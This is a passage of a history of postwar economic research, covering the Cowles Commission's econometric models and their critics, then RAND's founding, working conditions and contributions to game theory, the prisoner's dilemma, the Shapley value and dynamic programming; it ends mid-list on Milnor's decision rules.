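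The limited-information method shows how quickly this arrangement could work. On 24 December 1945 Abraham Girshick, a statistician at the Department of Agriculture, wrote to Marschak with a simple way of estimating a two-equation model. By 10 January Koopmans and Rubin had written a two-page note explaining why it worked, which the staff discussed on the 18th. Anderson and Rubin followed with a ten-page generalisation, and the whole team went through it on 8 and 15 February. Girshick and Wald received the minutes. The team had a general method less than eight weeks after Girshick's letter, though it was not published until 1949. Luck helped too, because Anderson had already worked out much of the algebra for his doctoral dissertation.

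Marschak and Koopmans directed the early work toward a small conference, held from 28 January to 1 February 1945. Marschak let Wald choose the dates and later judged that Wald had been as productive as all the other guests combined, including Haavelmo and Hotelling. The conference led to *Statistical Inference in Dynamic Economic Models*, which the Commission published as its tenth monograph in 1950. The economist Edmond Malinvaud called the meeting the most influential ever held on statistical inference in economics.

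The group's focus on one problem led it to turn away other work. Wald had no paper that fitted the programme, so he offered to speak on the connection he had just found between statistical inference and von Neumann's theory of games, but Marschak said no. Wald gave the talk to the university's mathematics club that week, and his work on the subject became a foundation of statistical decision theory. The refusal was reasonable, since the group had only five days to discuss its problem, but in hindsight it looks like a missed opportunity.

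The team broke up soon after its main results were ready. Anderson left for Columbia straight after a second conference in September 1946, and Hurwicz went back to Iowa that autumn. Haavelmo returned to Norway in March 1947, and Rubin moved to Princeton that summer. Klein, who had told Haavelmo in May that there had not been much excitement since Haavelmo left, went to Canada and then to Oslo. Marschak, worn down by the negotiations over money, handed the directorship to Koopmans in 1948. Better posts elsewhere and the end of the war explain most of these departures. Those who remained were also moving on to other subjects. In December 1948 the Harvard economist Gottfried Haberler said publicly that the Commission's econometric approach seemed to be "petering out rapidly", and Bjerkholt thinks he had a point.

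### Klein's models and Christ's test

Klein's task was to build a model of the American economy that improved on the one Tinbergen had made for the League of Nations. According to Bjerkholt's *Lawrence R. Klein 1920-2013*, he prepared three. Model I had three equations. Model II was a reduced form, meaning it was already solved so that each unknown depended only on predetermined variables. Model III, the serious one, had 16 equations covering consumption, investment, output, wages, housing, interest rates and money, and a first version was running in 1945.

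That year the economist Albert Hart and his colleagues at the Committee for Economic Development asked Klein for a trial forecast. Most experts expected a post-war depression with 8 to 10 million unemployed. Klein tended to agree, and warned that his model might be biased towards the same answer because it rested on data from depressed years. A few days later he reported, to his own surprise, that the model predicted no such depression. None came, and newspaper obituaries later credited Klein with predicting the boom, though he never published the forecast. The story rests on what Hart remembered in 1976 and Klein in 2006, so it is good evidence that the model changed Klein's mind but poor evidence of how accurate the model was.

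In one of the later, stricter tests, Andrew Marshall, a Chicago student who later became a strategist at RAND, checked Model III against the figures for 1946 and 1947. Christ reports that the output equation's estimates were too high by $61 billion and $38 billion, in 1934 prices. The consumption equation's estimates were too low by $13 billion and $14 billion, or about 15%. Three equations failed outright, and Marshall's test cast doubt on two more.

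Christ attributed the error in consumption to the public's holdings of money, which after the war were worth about twice as much, in real terms, as at any time between 1921 and 1939. Before the war they had followed a smooth trend, so Klein could not have told from his data whether they affected spending. This is a general weakness of estimating from history, since one can learn little from the data about the effect of something that has hardly varied.

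Christ then revised the model. He added money holdings to the consumption equation, replaced the output equation, removed several others and added two for wages, ending with 14 equations. He estimated the new model on data that included 1946 and 1947 but not the war years, and tested it on 1948. He compared it with two "naive models", one forecasting that next year's value will equal this year's and the other that it will change by as much as it did this year. Alfred Cowles had similarly judged his forecasters by comparing them with random choices.

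The econometric model did no better than the simple rules. Dimand and Rivot report from Friedman's comments on the paper that the model's errors were larger for about half of the variables and that its average error was, if anything, larger too. One year is a very small sample, and a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat for quantities that move slowly. But the model used actual 1948 figures for the variables it took as given, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. Christ ran similar comparisons on later versions of Klein's work, and the simple rules again did better, although a still later version beat them in a test by the economist Daniel Suits.

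### Friedman's objections

Milton Friedman, who joined the Chicago economics department in 1946 and often came to the Commission's seminars, had expected this result. In a memorandum to the Rockefeller Foundation, he described two "articles of faith" behind the work. One was that economists could already build a model of the whole economy that would predict reasonably well, and the other was that the model should be a system of simultaneous equations. He shared neither belief, but he thought the attempt deserved a fair trial, because most experiments in new fields fail and the few successes make up for the failures. His doubts were partly about the staff. He admired their ability but saw them mainly as mathematicians and statisticians who had never done careful quantitative work on a small part of the economy. He also proposed that the Commission say in advance what would count as failure,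 which would have been useful.

In the seminars Friedman asked how anyone could choose between the many different models that can fit the same few decades of data. He hinted that the results reflected the investigator's prejudices, and Koopmans once burst out, "But what if the investigator is honest?" Honesty does not solve the problem, though. Christ pointed out that economists usually chose a model after looking at the data, then calculated its margins of error as though they had chosen it beforehand, which made the margins too small. Marschak answered that more data would eventually reveal the right hypothesis. That is a fair answer, but annual data arrive slowly, and the economy may change in the meantime.

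Christ offered a better defence of the models. A structural model might show what would happen if the government changed its policy, which a naive forecast cannot, so it could be worth having even if it forecast no better. Friedman replied that believing in this ability was "an act of pure faith" until someone produced evidence for it. He was right to ask for evidence, but his argument does not show that such knowledge is impossible, and a government that wants to compare two policies needs more than an assumption that next year will resemble this one. Klein later took a modest view, writing in *Econometric contributions of the Cowles Commission, 1944-47. A retrospective view* (2013) that quantitative economics guides policymakers and helps people to understand the economy, but does not give very precise results.

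### Lucas, Sims and what economists kept

Large models in Klein's style spread through governments and central banks in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1976 Robert Lucas, also of Chicago, argued that they could not do the job Christ had claimed for them, because people's behaviour depends on their expectations, which depend on policy. Suppose farmers plant one more unit for each dollar they expect next year's price to rise, and about half of any price rise usually lasts. An economist who compares planting with current prices will find that farmers plant half a unit more when the price rises by a dollar. If the government then promises to keep prices from falling back, farmers will expect the whole dollar to last and will plant a full unit more. They respond to expected prices as before, but the old equation predicts only half the increase in planting.

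Frisch and Haavelmo had already insisted that a structural relation must hold when other parts of the economy change. Lucas in effect accepted their standard and argued that the existing models did not meet it. His followers built models that start from people's aims and constraints and derive how they would behave under each policy. Dimand and Rivot regard these models as an endorsement of the Cowles methodology, even though their builders sympathised with Friedman on policy. Defenders of the older approach, such as Ray Fair at Yale, replied that the size of the problem had to be tested. If people change their expectations slowly, or if policy seldom changes much, the old equations may still be a good guide.

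Christopher Sims attacked the identifying restrictions in 1980. A large model needs hundreds of assumptions that one variable has no direct effect on another, and Sims thought most of them were not credible. Even the assumption that rainfall has no direct effect on demand for wheat is open to doubt, since a household that hears of a drought may stock up on flour before the harvest. Sims proposed vector autoregressions, in which each variable depends on the past values of all the variables and the economist imposes very little theory. *Cowles commission structural equation approach in light of nonstationary time series analysis* describes them as a useful way to summarise data and make predictions. To work out what a policy causes, users of vector autoregressions had to bring back some identifying assumptions, though usually far fewer than Klein needed. They call the result a structural vector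 autoregression.

Economists have kept more of Cowles's concepts than of its models. Haavelmo won the Nobel prize in 1989 for clarifying the probability foundations of econometrics, and his view that economic data need a probability model is now standard. Identification is one of the first things economists ask about in applied seminars. Instrumental variables have probably worked best in studies of individuals and firms. To estimate how schooling affects wages, for example, an economist looks for something that changes schooling and affects wages only through schooling. Psychologists and education researchers also use structural equations. Central banks still run large models of the whole economy, but they usually check them against smaller ones and adjust the forecasts by judgement.

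## RAND from 1946, an open-ended contract and its working conditions

In the autumn of 1945, while Marschak was piecing together salaries in Chicago, General Henry "Hap" Arnold was trying to keep a much larger group of scientists working for the Army Air Forces, which he commanded. He told the Secretary of War that scientific planning had to begin years before the research itself. But Rescher's *Early RAND as a Talent Incubator* explains that the senior scientists who had helped during the war wanted to return to their careers. Arnold needed a new organisation that civilians would be willing to join.

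### From Douglas Aircraft to an independent corporation

*The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) traces the plan to a meeting in October 1945. Arnold met Edward Bowles, an adviser from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three men from Douglas Aircraft: Donald Douglas, its president; Arthur Raymond, its chief engineer; and Franklin Collbohm, an engineer. Collbohm had worked with Bowles and Raymond on making B-29 bombing raids more effective. By March 1946 Project RAND was a separate division of Douglas. Less than two years later it had more than 200 professional staff.

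RAND's first job left little time for reflection. Major General Curtis LeMay wanted a feasibility study of satellites within three weeks because he knew that the Navy had commissioned one. RAND's engineers finished their 324-page study two days before the Navy's arrived.

The arrangement with Douglas soon became awkward, because the company sold aircraft to the Air Force and also employed the people who advised the Air Force on its future. By 1948 its managers feared that this apparent conflict of interest would lose them contracts, and RAND's researchers were increasingly uncomfortable in a firm built around products. *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation* (Fisher and Walker) reports that the Air Force's chief of staff approved a separation in February 1948. The RAND Corporation came into being on 14 May and took over the contract on 1 November. Collbohm tried to recruit a president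 from outside, failed, and did the job himself until 1967.

The Ford Foundation's loan and guarantee provided $1 million, enough to cover about three and a half months of RAND's 1948 budget. This money served as a reserve, while the Air Force still paid for the research. The Foundation's backing also helped RAND put up its own building. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the Foundation enlarged its loan in 1952 so that RAND could take up new subjects, including computers and social problems.

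### The terms of the contract

The contract described Project RAND as "a continuing program of scientific study and research" that would give the Air Force independent analyses. The Air Force funded the work under that name until 1976, and afterwards as Project AIR FORCE. In 1948 RAND had 225 employees and a budget of $3.5 million, or about $15,600 per employee.

RAND's rights to start its own studies and decline requests were part of a wider understanding with the Air Force. *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a RAND anniversary volume, lists the founders' principles. The project would cover nearly everything that concerned the Air Force, with special attention to long-term questions. Its analysts would have ready access to decision-makers but would not have to defend Air Force doctrine. RAND would choose its own subjects as far as possible. An anniversary volume naturally presents the relationship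 favorably, but former staff describe the same terms.

*Early RAND* (Digby 2001) collects their recollections. Ed Barlow, who joined the electronics department in December 1948, recalled that Collbohm thought the Air Force should not tell RAND what to study, when to have a result, or what the answer should be. Collbohm was just as firm that the Air Force should be RAND's only client. The staff understood that they would not discuss their findings outside Air Force circles. In 1960 Barlow told Collbohm he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something else, perhaps more constructive. Collbohm said he could, but there would be no money to pay him.

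As Barlow's story shows, a researcher could choose almost any problem that had some connection with national security, but needed another source of money to leave military matters altogether. The one-client rule had at least one large exception. After 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear research, became the main funder of RAND's nuclear physics department.

### Why an air force wanted mathematicians

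Mathematicians came to RAND largely because of the Applied Mathematics Panel, a wartime research office under Warren Weaver. Late in the war its staff worked on "military worth", a general measure planners could use to compare weapons and tactics, but they did not manage to turn the idea into usable methods. Three of them, John Williams, Olaf Helmer and Edwin Paxson, joined a section at RAND that took up the same problem.

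An example with invented numbers shows why the problem is mathematical. One bomber carries 10 tons of bombs, and on each mission the enemy shoots down 10% of these aircraft before they reach the target. A second bomber has extra guns, so it carries only 8 tons, but the enemy shoots down only 5%. On a single mission, the first delivers 9 tons on average and the second 7.6. If the aircraft fly until they are shot down, the first completes an average of 9 missions and delivers 90 tons, while the second completes 19 and delivers 152. Which bomber is better therefore depends on how long the war lasts, and also on how the enemy responds to the extra guns.

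In December 1946 Williams and Helmer met several consultants to agree on a programme. Samuel Wilks, a Princeton mathematician, wanted to rely on hard data, such as the number of weapons available and the damage each could do, because results became less reliable the further they moved from such data. Helmer wanted methods for making decisions under uncertainty, which would have to account for how people behave. The group settled closer to Helmer's position, and Hounshell credits this decision with some of RAND's most outstanding research. But RAND's first big study of strategic bombing went badly wrong, which showed its analysts that Wilks's concern was also reasonable.

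Williams wrote to Collbohm in 1947 that the success of scientific methods on small, isolated parts of warfare during the war suggested they might work on the whole subject. This was a bold extrapolation, because the wartime methods assumed fixed conditions, whereas a theory of war had to deal with changing conditions and an enemy who responds. RAND therefore needed new mathematics, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's recent book on games looked like an ideal place to start.

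The section soon split, after some discord, into departments of mathematics, economics and social science. Hounshell gives each department's share of the research budget in the first half of 1949:

| Department | Share of research budget |
|---|---|
| Missiles | 29% |
| Electronics | 20% |
| Aircraft | 13% |
| Mathematics | 12% |
| Social science | 11% |
| Nuclear physics | 9% |
| Economics | 6% |

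RAND was thus mainly an engineering organisation, and the departments now famous for theory spent less than a third of its research money. Even so, if the research budget was close to the $3.5 million of 1948, the mathematics department's 12% share came to about $420,000 a year, more than fifteen times the Cowles Commission's whole income in 1939, before adjusting for inflation. The mathematicians could also take on expensive projects of their own. In 1949 Williams and others decided that no computer on the market would do, so they had one built at RAND. They named it the Johnniac, after von Neumann, and it was running by 1953 or 1954 (accounts differ).

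### Young recruits and open doors

RAND's first managers came from the aerospace industry. By Rescher's account, they hired almost entirely people aged 25 to 35, who were cheaper than established scientists and still had reputations to make. Alongside the expected physicists, engineers, economists and mathematicians, they hired social scientists and several logicians. Rescher argues that RAND hired able people first and let them find the problems. Most research organisations choose a problem first and then look for people to solve it.

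According to Rescher, recruits had to be able to get a security clearance and had to work at RAND's offices in Santa Monica during normal business hours. RAND encouraged them to keep their doors open. Since they had free time, they visited one another and often worked together as a result. Rescher calls the attendance rule a stroke of genius and thinks these contacts were the secret of RAND's success.

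The rule had exceptions. When Barlow caught polio in 1952, RAND kept him on salary and supplied a safe so that he could read secret papers in bed. Phyllis Greifinger, a physicist who was expecting her first child, began consulting for the engineering department in 1955 and could choose her hours and work at home. A friend from graduate school who already worked at RAND had helped her get the job, and three years later helped her husband get one too.

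Rescher was on the early staff, and his account of young people working "virtually without supervision" may be a little too favourable. Barlow remembered critical internal reviews before any work left RAND. In the 1996 volume Carl Builder, a long-serving RAND analyst, writes that a researcher with a new idea often had to get it past sceptical specialists and nervous managers before the Air Force heard it. But these checks applied to finished work and seem to have left researchers fairly free to choose their subjects. In 1956 a new arrival studied foreign aid, which Collbohm disliked. The first briefing plainly left Collbohm unconvinced, but he did not interfere, and the study was published as a book in 1960.

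The 1953 headquarters, with courtyards Williams had planned to encourage chance meetings, suited these habits. Invention & Technology describes small, quiet offices on two floors and no traditional laboratories, since nearly everyone worked with pencil and paper. The building cannot have caused RAND's early successes, because half of the decade Rescher admires was over before anyone moved in.

### Summer visitors

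RAND brought in university researchers as consultants, many of them for the summer. Arrow came back in 1949, a year after his first visit, and finished the report that became his doctoral dissertation and his book on social choice. Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the physicists Luis Alvarez and Edward Teller were also consultants.

RAND also used these visits to recruit. The mathematician Richard Bellman spent a couple of summers there, where he encountered problems in game theory, numerical methods and the mathematics of large systems. He liked them so much that in September 1952 he gave up a tenured post at Stanford University to join RAND, where he stayed for thirteen years. The summer visits let Bellman and RAND try each other out before he took that risk.

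People at RAND liked to call it "a university without students". Its departments followed academic disciplines, and their members published in academic journals, so researchers could return to a university with their work still known to other academics. Projects often drew people from several departments.

### The estimate that a quarter of the work was basic

Rescher estimates that about a quarter of RAND's work in its first decade dealt with basic questions in fields such as game theory, applied mathematics and computation, often with little or no connection to military matters. He supposes that the managers knew this and accepted it as necessary for keeping a first-rate research staff.

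The figure is best read as an informed insider's impression. Rescher applies it to RAND's "productivity" in one place and to its research in another, and the share could differ a good deal depending on whether one counts reports, hours or dollars. By 1962 Bellman alone had written about 75 unclassified research memoranda and 250 papers, so counting publications would give mathematics a very large share. As a rough check, mathematics, economics and social science together received 29% of the budget in 1949. That is compatible with a quarter but does not confirm it, since much of the economists' and social scientists' work, such as estimating Soviet output, was directly useful to the Air Force.

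It is also hard to say which work was basic. Dantzig and his colleagues developed linear programming between 1947 and 1952 on an Air Force project at the Pentagon, and RAND's researchers extended it in the following decade. A theorem about linear programmes could contribute to mathematics and, a few years later, become part of a method for planning supplies. Rescher's estimate probably gives a rough idea of how much slack the Air Force allowed, but a funder should not treat 25% as a tested formula.

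### Who could not take part

Early RAND was open only to people with security clearances. New staff had to wait for theirs, and in 1955 RAND did not have room for all of them in its building. Greifinger, for example, worked in a rented office downtown.

People who already had a clearance could lose it. Bellman had serious trouble keeping his in the 1950s, and some colleagues shunned him before he succeeded. Hounshell notes that Bellman's autobiography leaves unclear why they shunned him. They may have suspected him of being a communist, or heard that he had given the FBI the names of communists he had known at Princeton.

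The government normally gave clearances only to American citizens, including naturalized ones such as von Neumann, who came from Budapest and had become a citizen before the war. Marschak could make Haavelmo, a Norwegian, a research associate at Cowles, but RAND would have found it very difficult to employ him.

Despite the policy on open doors, tighter security rules also cut the nuclear physics department off from the rest of RAND as the department did more work for the Atomic Energy Commission. Outsiders had to wait for some of RAND's results. Hounshell writes that Dantzig's paper on the simplex method stayed classified until 1951, although the economists and mathematicians at the Cowles conference of June 1949 had already heard about the method.

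## Game theory and decision theory at RAND

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book contained a complete theory of two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Its theory of other games was much less settled. RAND's staff and consultants worked on both kinds of game, and later on decisions made under uncertainty with no opponent.

### The minimax theorem and what it left open

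Von Neumann had proved the central result in 1928 for zero-sum games, in which two players' winnings always add up to zero. In matching pennies, for example, Ann and Ben each lay down a coin. If the coins match, Ben pays Ann a dollar, and if they differ, Ann pays Ben a dollar. Any fixed choice is risky for Ann because Ben may guess it, but she can avoid this risk by choosing at random. If she plays heads with probability p, she wins on average 2p − 1 dollars when Ben plays heads and 1 − 2p when he plays tails. The smaller of these amounts is largest at p = ½, where both are zero. Ben can keep her average winnings to zero in the same way.

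The minimax theorem covers every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options. Let A be the table of payments to Ann, and let x and y be the probabilities with which Ann and Ben choose their options. Then

- max over x of (min over y of xAy) = min over y of (max over x of xAy)

The left side is the most Ann can guarantee herself on average, and the right side is the least Ben can hold her to. Because the two are equal, the game has a definite value. The best strategies can be surprising. If a match on heads pays Ann $3 instead of $1, she should play heads only a third of the time, because Ben would avoid heads if she played it more often. The game is then worth a third of a dollar to her.

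But most conflicts are not zero-sum. Two countries at war usually both want to avoid the worst kinds of destruction, and a buyer and a seller both want a deal. For such games von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the players would form coalitions and bargain, but their theory usually allowed many ways of dividing the gains. In 1950 John Nash, a Princeton graduate student who became a RAND consultant, instead proposed what is now called a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. He proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random.

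### Fictitious play

The minimax theorem guarantees that good strategies exist but does not provide a quick way to find them. This was a practical difficulty for RAND, because a military game might have hundreds of options on each side and computers were slow. Around 1949 George Brown, a RAND mathematician, suggested letting two imaginary players learn from each other:

1. Each player makes any first choice.
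2. Before every later round, each player counts how often the opponent has made each choice so far.
3. Each player then makes the choice that would do best against an opponent who picks at random with those frequencies.
4. After many rounds, the players' own frequencies serve as estimates of their best strategies.

The table shows this procedure in matching pennies, with both players starting on heads. Ann tries to match the side Ben has chosen more often so far, and Ben tries to avoid the side Ann has chosen more often. If the other player's choices are tied, a player repeats their own last choice.

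| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's heads and tails so far | Ben's heads and tails so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Heads | Tails | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| 5 | Tails | Tails | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |
| 6 | Tails | Tails | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| 7 | Tails | Tails | 3, 4 | 1, 6 |
| 8 | Tails | Heads | 3, 5 | 2, 6 |

Ann's share of heads is 100% after 3 rounds, 23% after 13, 68% after 31 and 37% after 57. The swings shrink, and the share slowly approaches one half. In 1951 Julia Robinson, also at RAND, proved that the players' frequencies approach optimal strategies in every finite zero-sum game.

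Her proof does not extend to games in which the players have some interests in common. Lloyd Shapley, another RAND mathematician, later found a game with three options for each player in which the frequencies circle the only equilibrium and never settle. Players can therefore learn in a fairly sensible way and still never reach a Nash equilibrium.

Linear programming gives exact solutions to zero-sum games, so analysts seldom need Brown's fictitious play for small ones. Economists still use it as a simple model of learning, and AI researchers use it too. Google DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, partly with a variant in which the program plays against its own earlier versions.

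### The prisoner's dilemma experiment

In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, both at RAND, tested whether people would play an equilibrium when it paid them badly. They expected their game to be a demanding test, according to Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993). Two people played it 100 times and learned only each other's choices. *fairness vs goodness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, identifies the players as Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics department.

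The table gives the payoffs in cents, with Alchian's first. "Cooperate" and "defect" are the names that later researchers gave to the choices.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

In a single round, each man does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Alchian, for example, gets 1 cent by defecting and half a cent by cooperating if Williams cooperates. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and over 100 rounds it would have given Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. Cooperating throughout would have given Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents.

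Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. Together with the earnings, these counts imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, only Alchian defected in 18, and only Williams defected in 8.

The players also wrote notes during the game. Alchian began by expecting both of them to defect, while Williams saw early that cooperation would pay. They mostly cooperated after about ten rounds, but Alchian still defected occasionally because cooperation earned Williams twice as much as it earned him. Williams usually punished him in the next round. "He can't stand success," Williams complained, while Alchian wrote, "He won't share." Both cooperated from round 83 to round 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

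*fairness vs goodness* treats this as a quarrel about fairness, in which Alchian wanted roughly equal totals and Williams wanted the largest joint total. If so, the penny payoffs did not fully measure what Alchian cared about, so the two men were not quite playing the game Flood and Dresher had designed.

Nash had a different objection, which Flood and Dresher printed in their report. He argued that the players were in one long game with 100 moves, so a strategy had to include reactions to what the other player had done. Constant defection was still the only equilibrium outcome. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in round 100, so cooperating in round 99 can't earn cooperation in return, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But Nash doubted that anyone could reason this way through 100 rounds.

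He suggested that the players would do something closer to cooperating until the other defects, then defecting for ever. If both follow that rule, the most Alchian can gain by departing from it is half a cent on his 50 cents, by defecting in the last round. The most Williams can gain is one cent on his dollar. The rule is therefore very nearly an equilibrium. It becomes an exact one if the players don't know when the game will end and, with these payoffs, the chance of another round is always at least two in three.

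Nash expected a little aggression at the end, which is what happened, and he was surprised only by how inefficient the two players had been. As a better test, he proposed rotating the players and not telling them about earlier choices until the end. Flood and Dresher welcomed his comments but still thought that a split-the-difference principle explained such games better than equilibrium did. In *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood suggested adding this principle to bargaining theory to determine the exact payments between two people.

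Nash's reading seems better, since cooperation lasted almost to the end and then collapsed. Still, one pair of players, one of them a RAND mathematician, cannot show how people usually behave. Roth notes that later experimenters have often found the same mixture of cooperation and defection, but the amount of cooperation varied a good deal. In a RAND paper, *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) traced contradictory results mainly to differences in technique between economists and psychologists.

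The game got its name from a story that Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, wrote for a talk at Stanford in May 1950. Rasmusen (2005) traced the story to Tucker's unpublished handout by writing to him. In the story, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a common view is that the story illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality.

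Social scientists have since applied the game to arms races and to public goods such as clean air, which people can enjoy without contributing. Flood and Dresher hoped someone would resolve the dilemma with a better theory of non-zero-sum games. Nobody did, but their example has probably reached more people than any theorem from RAND.

### The 1952 conference in Santa Monica

Interest in such experiments grew quickly. In 1952, the University of Michigan and the Ford Foundation sponsored a conference on how to design experiments on decision-making. Roth explains that they held it in Santa Monica so that RAND's game theorists and experimenters could attend.

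For one of the papers, Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, Nash and Evar Nering had small groups bargain over how to form coalitions and share the proceeds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory placed few limits on how people could negotiate, which made its predictions hard to test. The experimenters therefore hid the identities of a player's opponents in some games and allowed only a few kinds of offer and reply. They paid players in proportion to their winnings. The results gave mixed support to the theories being tested.

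Their advice on method has lasted longer. They warned against keeping the same players together, since people tend to treat a run of games as one longer game, as Nash had said of Alchian and Williams. They also recommended unsymmetrical games, because players in symmetrical ones often just agreed on equal shares. This second recommendation came from watching the players and had no basis in the theory.

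The reason people choose equal shares is not obvious. Kalisch and colleagues thought the players wanted to be fair. The economist Thomas Schelling, who soon afterwards spent a year at RAND, suggested that people choose equal shares because they need some way to coordinate and an equal split is the most prominent choice. In 1957 he asked people how much of $100 they would claim if they could not talk to their partner and both would get nothing if their claims added up to more than $100. Claiming $50 is sensible here even for someone who doesn't care about fairness.

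Psychologists also influenced RAND's experiments. In *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments*, Flood studied how players improve over a series of games, using a model that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had devised for the behaviour of rats. A talk by the psychologist W. K. Estes, probably at the Santa Monica conference, prompted Flood to examine what people do when they wrongly believe their surroundings are changing. He reported in *The Influence of Environmental Non-Stationarity in a Sequential Decision-Making Experiment* that they tended to spend more time on the poorer options. This is wasteful when nothing has changed, though it would be sensible if a poor option might have improved.

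Economists today usually pay the people in their experiments according to how well they do, and they often rotate players between rounds.

### The Shapley value

In his work on coalitions, Shapley asked how much taking part in a game is worth to a player, rather than trying to predict how people would bargain. A person deciding whether to enter a negotiation needs a single figure, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory usually gave a range of possible outcomes.

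Shapley published his answer in 1953. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in random order, and that each receives whatever his or her arrival adds to what the group can earn. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all the possible orders. For n players it is

- the sum, over every group S that leaves the player out, of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [what S earns with the player − what S earns without]

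where s is the size of the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before the player.

Suppose Lena owns a left glove, and Rosa and Rob each own a right glove. A pair sells for $1, and a single glove is worth nothing.

| Order of arrival | Who completes the pair |
|---|---|
| Lena, Rosa, Rob | Rosa |
| Lena, Rob, Rosa | Rob |
| Rosa, Lena, Rob | Lena |
| Rosa, Rob, Lena | Lena |
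| Rob, Lena, Rosa | Lena |
| Rob, Rosa, Lena | Lena |

Lena completes the pair in four of the six orders, so her value is 2/3. Rosa and Rob complete it in one order each, so they each have a value of 1/6.

Shapley showed that only this rule meets four conditions. The players' values add up to everything the whole group can earn. Players who contribute equally to every group get the same value, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If the players take part in two separate games, each player's value for the two games together is the sum of that player's values for each.

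The last condition is the least obvious. The Shapley value is more useful for sharing credit or costs than for predicting who will win a negotiation, though it is easy to misread as a forecast. If Lena got 2/3 of the dollar and the others 1/6 each, Lena and Rob could leave Rosa out and share her 1/6 between them. If Rosa and Rob competed, they could undercut each other until Lena had almost the whole dollar. Lena's 2/3 lies between that outcome and an even split, which would be more likely if Rosa and Rob agreed to bargain as one.

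In 1954 Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used the Shapley value to measure voting power. The United Nations Security Council then had five permanent members and six others, and a decision needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If the members join a coalition in random order, one of the five casts the deciding vote 98.7% of the time. Accountants can use the Shapley value to divide shared costs between departments. Data scientists use it to explain individual predictions, for example by estimating how much an applicant's income and age each contributed to a credit score.

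### Stochastic games and dynamic programming

In 1953 Shapley also extended the theory of zero-sum games to conflicts that change as they proceed. A stochastic game has a set of possible states, such as the number of aircraft each side has left. In each state both players choose an action at the same time. Their choices determine a payment and the probabilities of moving to each of the other states, and the game always has some chance of ending.

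Suppose a bomber can fly by a northern or a southern route, and the defender can guard only one of them. If the bomber takes the unguarded route, it hits its target, which is worth 1 to the attacker, and the game ends. If it meets the fighters, it escapes half the time and can try again, and otherwise the game ends with a payment of 0. Let v be the value of the game to the attacker. Both sides should choose each route half the time, so

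- v = ½ × 1 + ½ × (½ × v)

which gives v = 2/3. Shapley proved that every finite game of this kind has a value, and that the players need to look only at the current state, since how they reached it doesn't matter.

His proof also provides a way to calculate the value. If the first guess for v is 0, the right side of the equation gives 0.5. Putting in 0.5 gives 0.625, and the next step gives 0.656. Each step here cuts the error by three quarters, so the sequence soon gets very close to 2/3. In a larger game, each step requires solving a small zero-sum game for every state.

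Bellman was developing dynamic programming at RAND at the same time, to handle long sequences of decisions by one person or organisation. According to INFORMS, he was partly motivated by RAND's first big study of strategic bombing, whose analysts had to judge decoys and other parts of a bomber force by their effect on the whole campaign. The first RAND report on the method appeared in 1953.

Bellman's central idea was that, whatever a person has already decided, the remaining decisions should be the best ones for the resulting situation. A planner can therefore work backwards from the last decision. Suppose a commander has one decoy and three raids to fly. Before each raid, the commander learns whether the decoy would save one, two or three bombers, with each number equally likely.

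- On the last raid, the commander should use the decoy whatever the number is. It saves 2 bombers on average.
- On the second raid, waiting is worth 2, so the commander should hold the decoy back if it would save only one. A decoy still unused at this point is worth (2 + 2 + 3)/3, or about 2.33.
- On the first raid, waiting is worth 2.33, so the commander should use the decoy only if it would save three. The whole plan saves (2.33 + 2.33 + 3)/3, or about 2.56 bombers on average, compared with 2 if the commander always used the decoy at once.

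The two theories are closely related. For dynamic programming, let v(s) be the value of state s, r the immediate payoff, and P(t) the probability of moving to state t, which depends on the action a. Then

- v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + the sum over t of P(t) × v(t)]

In a stochastic game, the reward r and the transition probabilities P depend on both players' actions, and Shapley's equation uses the value of a small zero-sum game where Bellman's uses a maximum. If the opponent has only one action in every state, Shapley's equation becomes Bellman's.

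Bellman knew that his method had a serious limit, which he called the curse of dimensionality. A problem with ten quantities, each of which can take 100 values, has 10²⁰ states, far too many to list. Engineers and planners nevertheless use dynamic programming to manage stocks and find short routes, and biologists use it to compare DNA sequences. It is also the basis of reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns from trial and reward. Modern systems partly avoid the curse by estimating v with a neural network. When several programs learn together, researchers usually model the problem as a stochastic game.

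### Milnor's games against nature

In many decisions there is no opponent at all. A planner may not know what the weather, a new technology or the economy will do, and may have no good basis for assigning probabilities. By 1951 economists and statisticians had proposed at least four rules for this situation:

- Laplace's rule is to treat every possible state of the world as equally likely and choose the plan with the highest average.
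- Wald's rule, or maximin, is to choose the plan whose worst result is best. It came from the work on statistics and games that Marschak had turned away from his 1945 conference.
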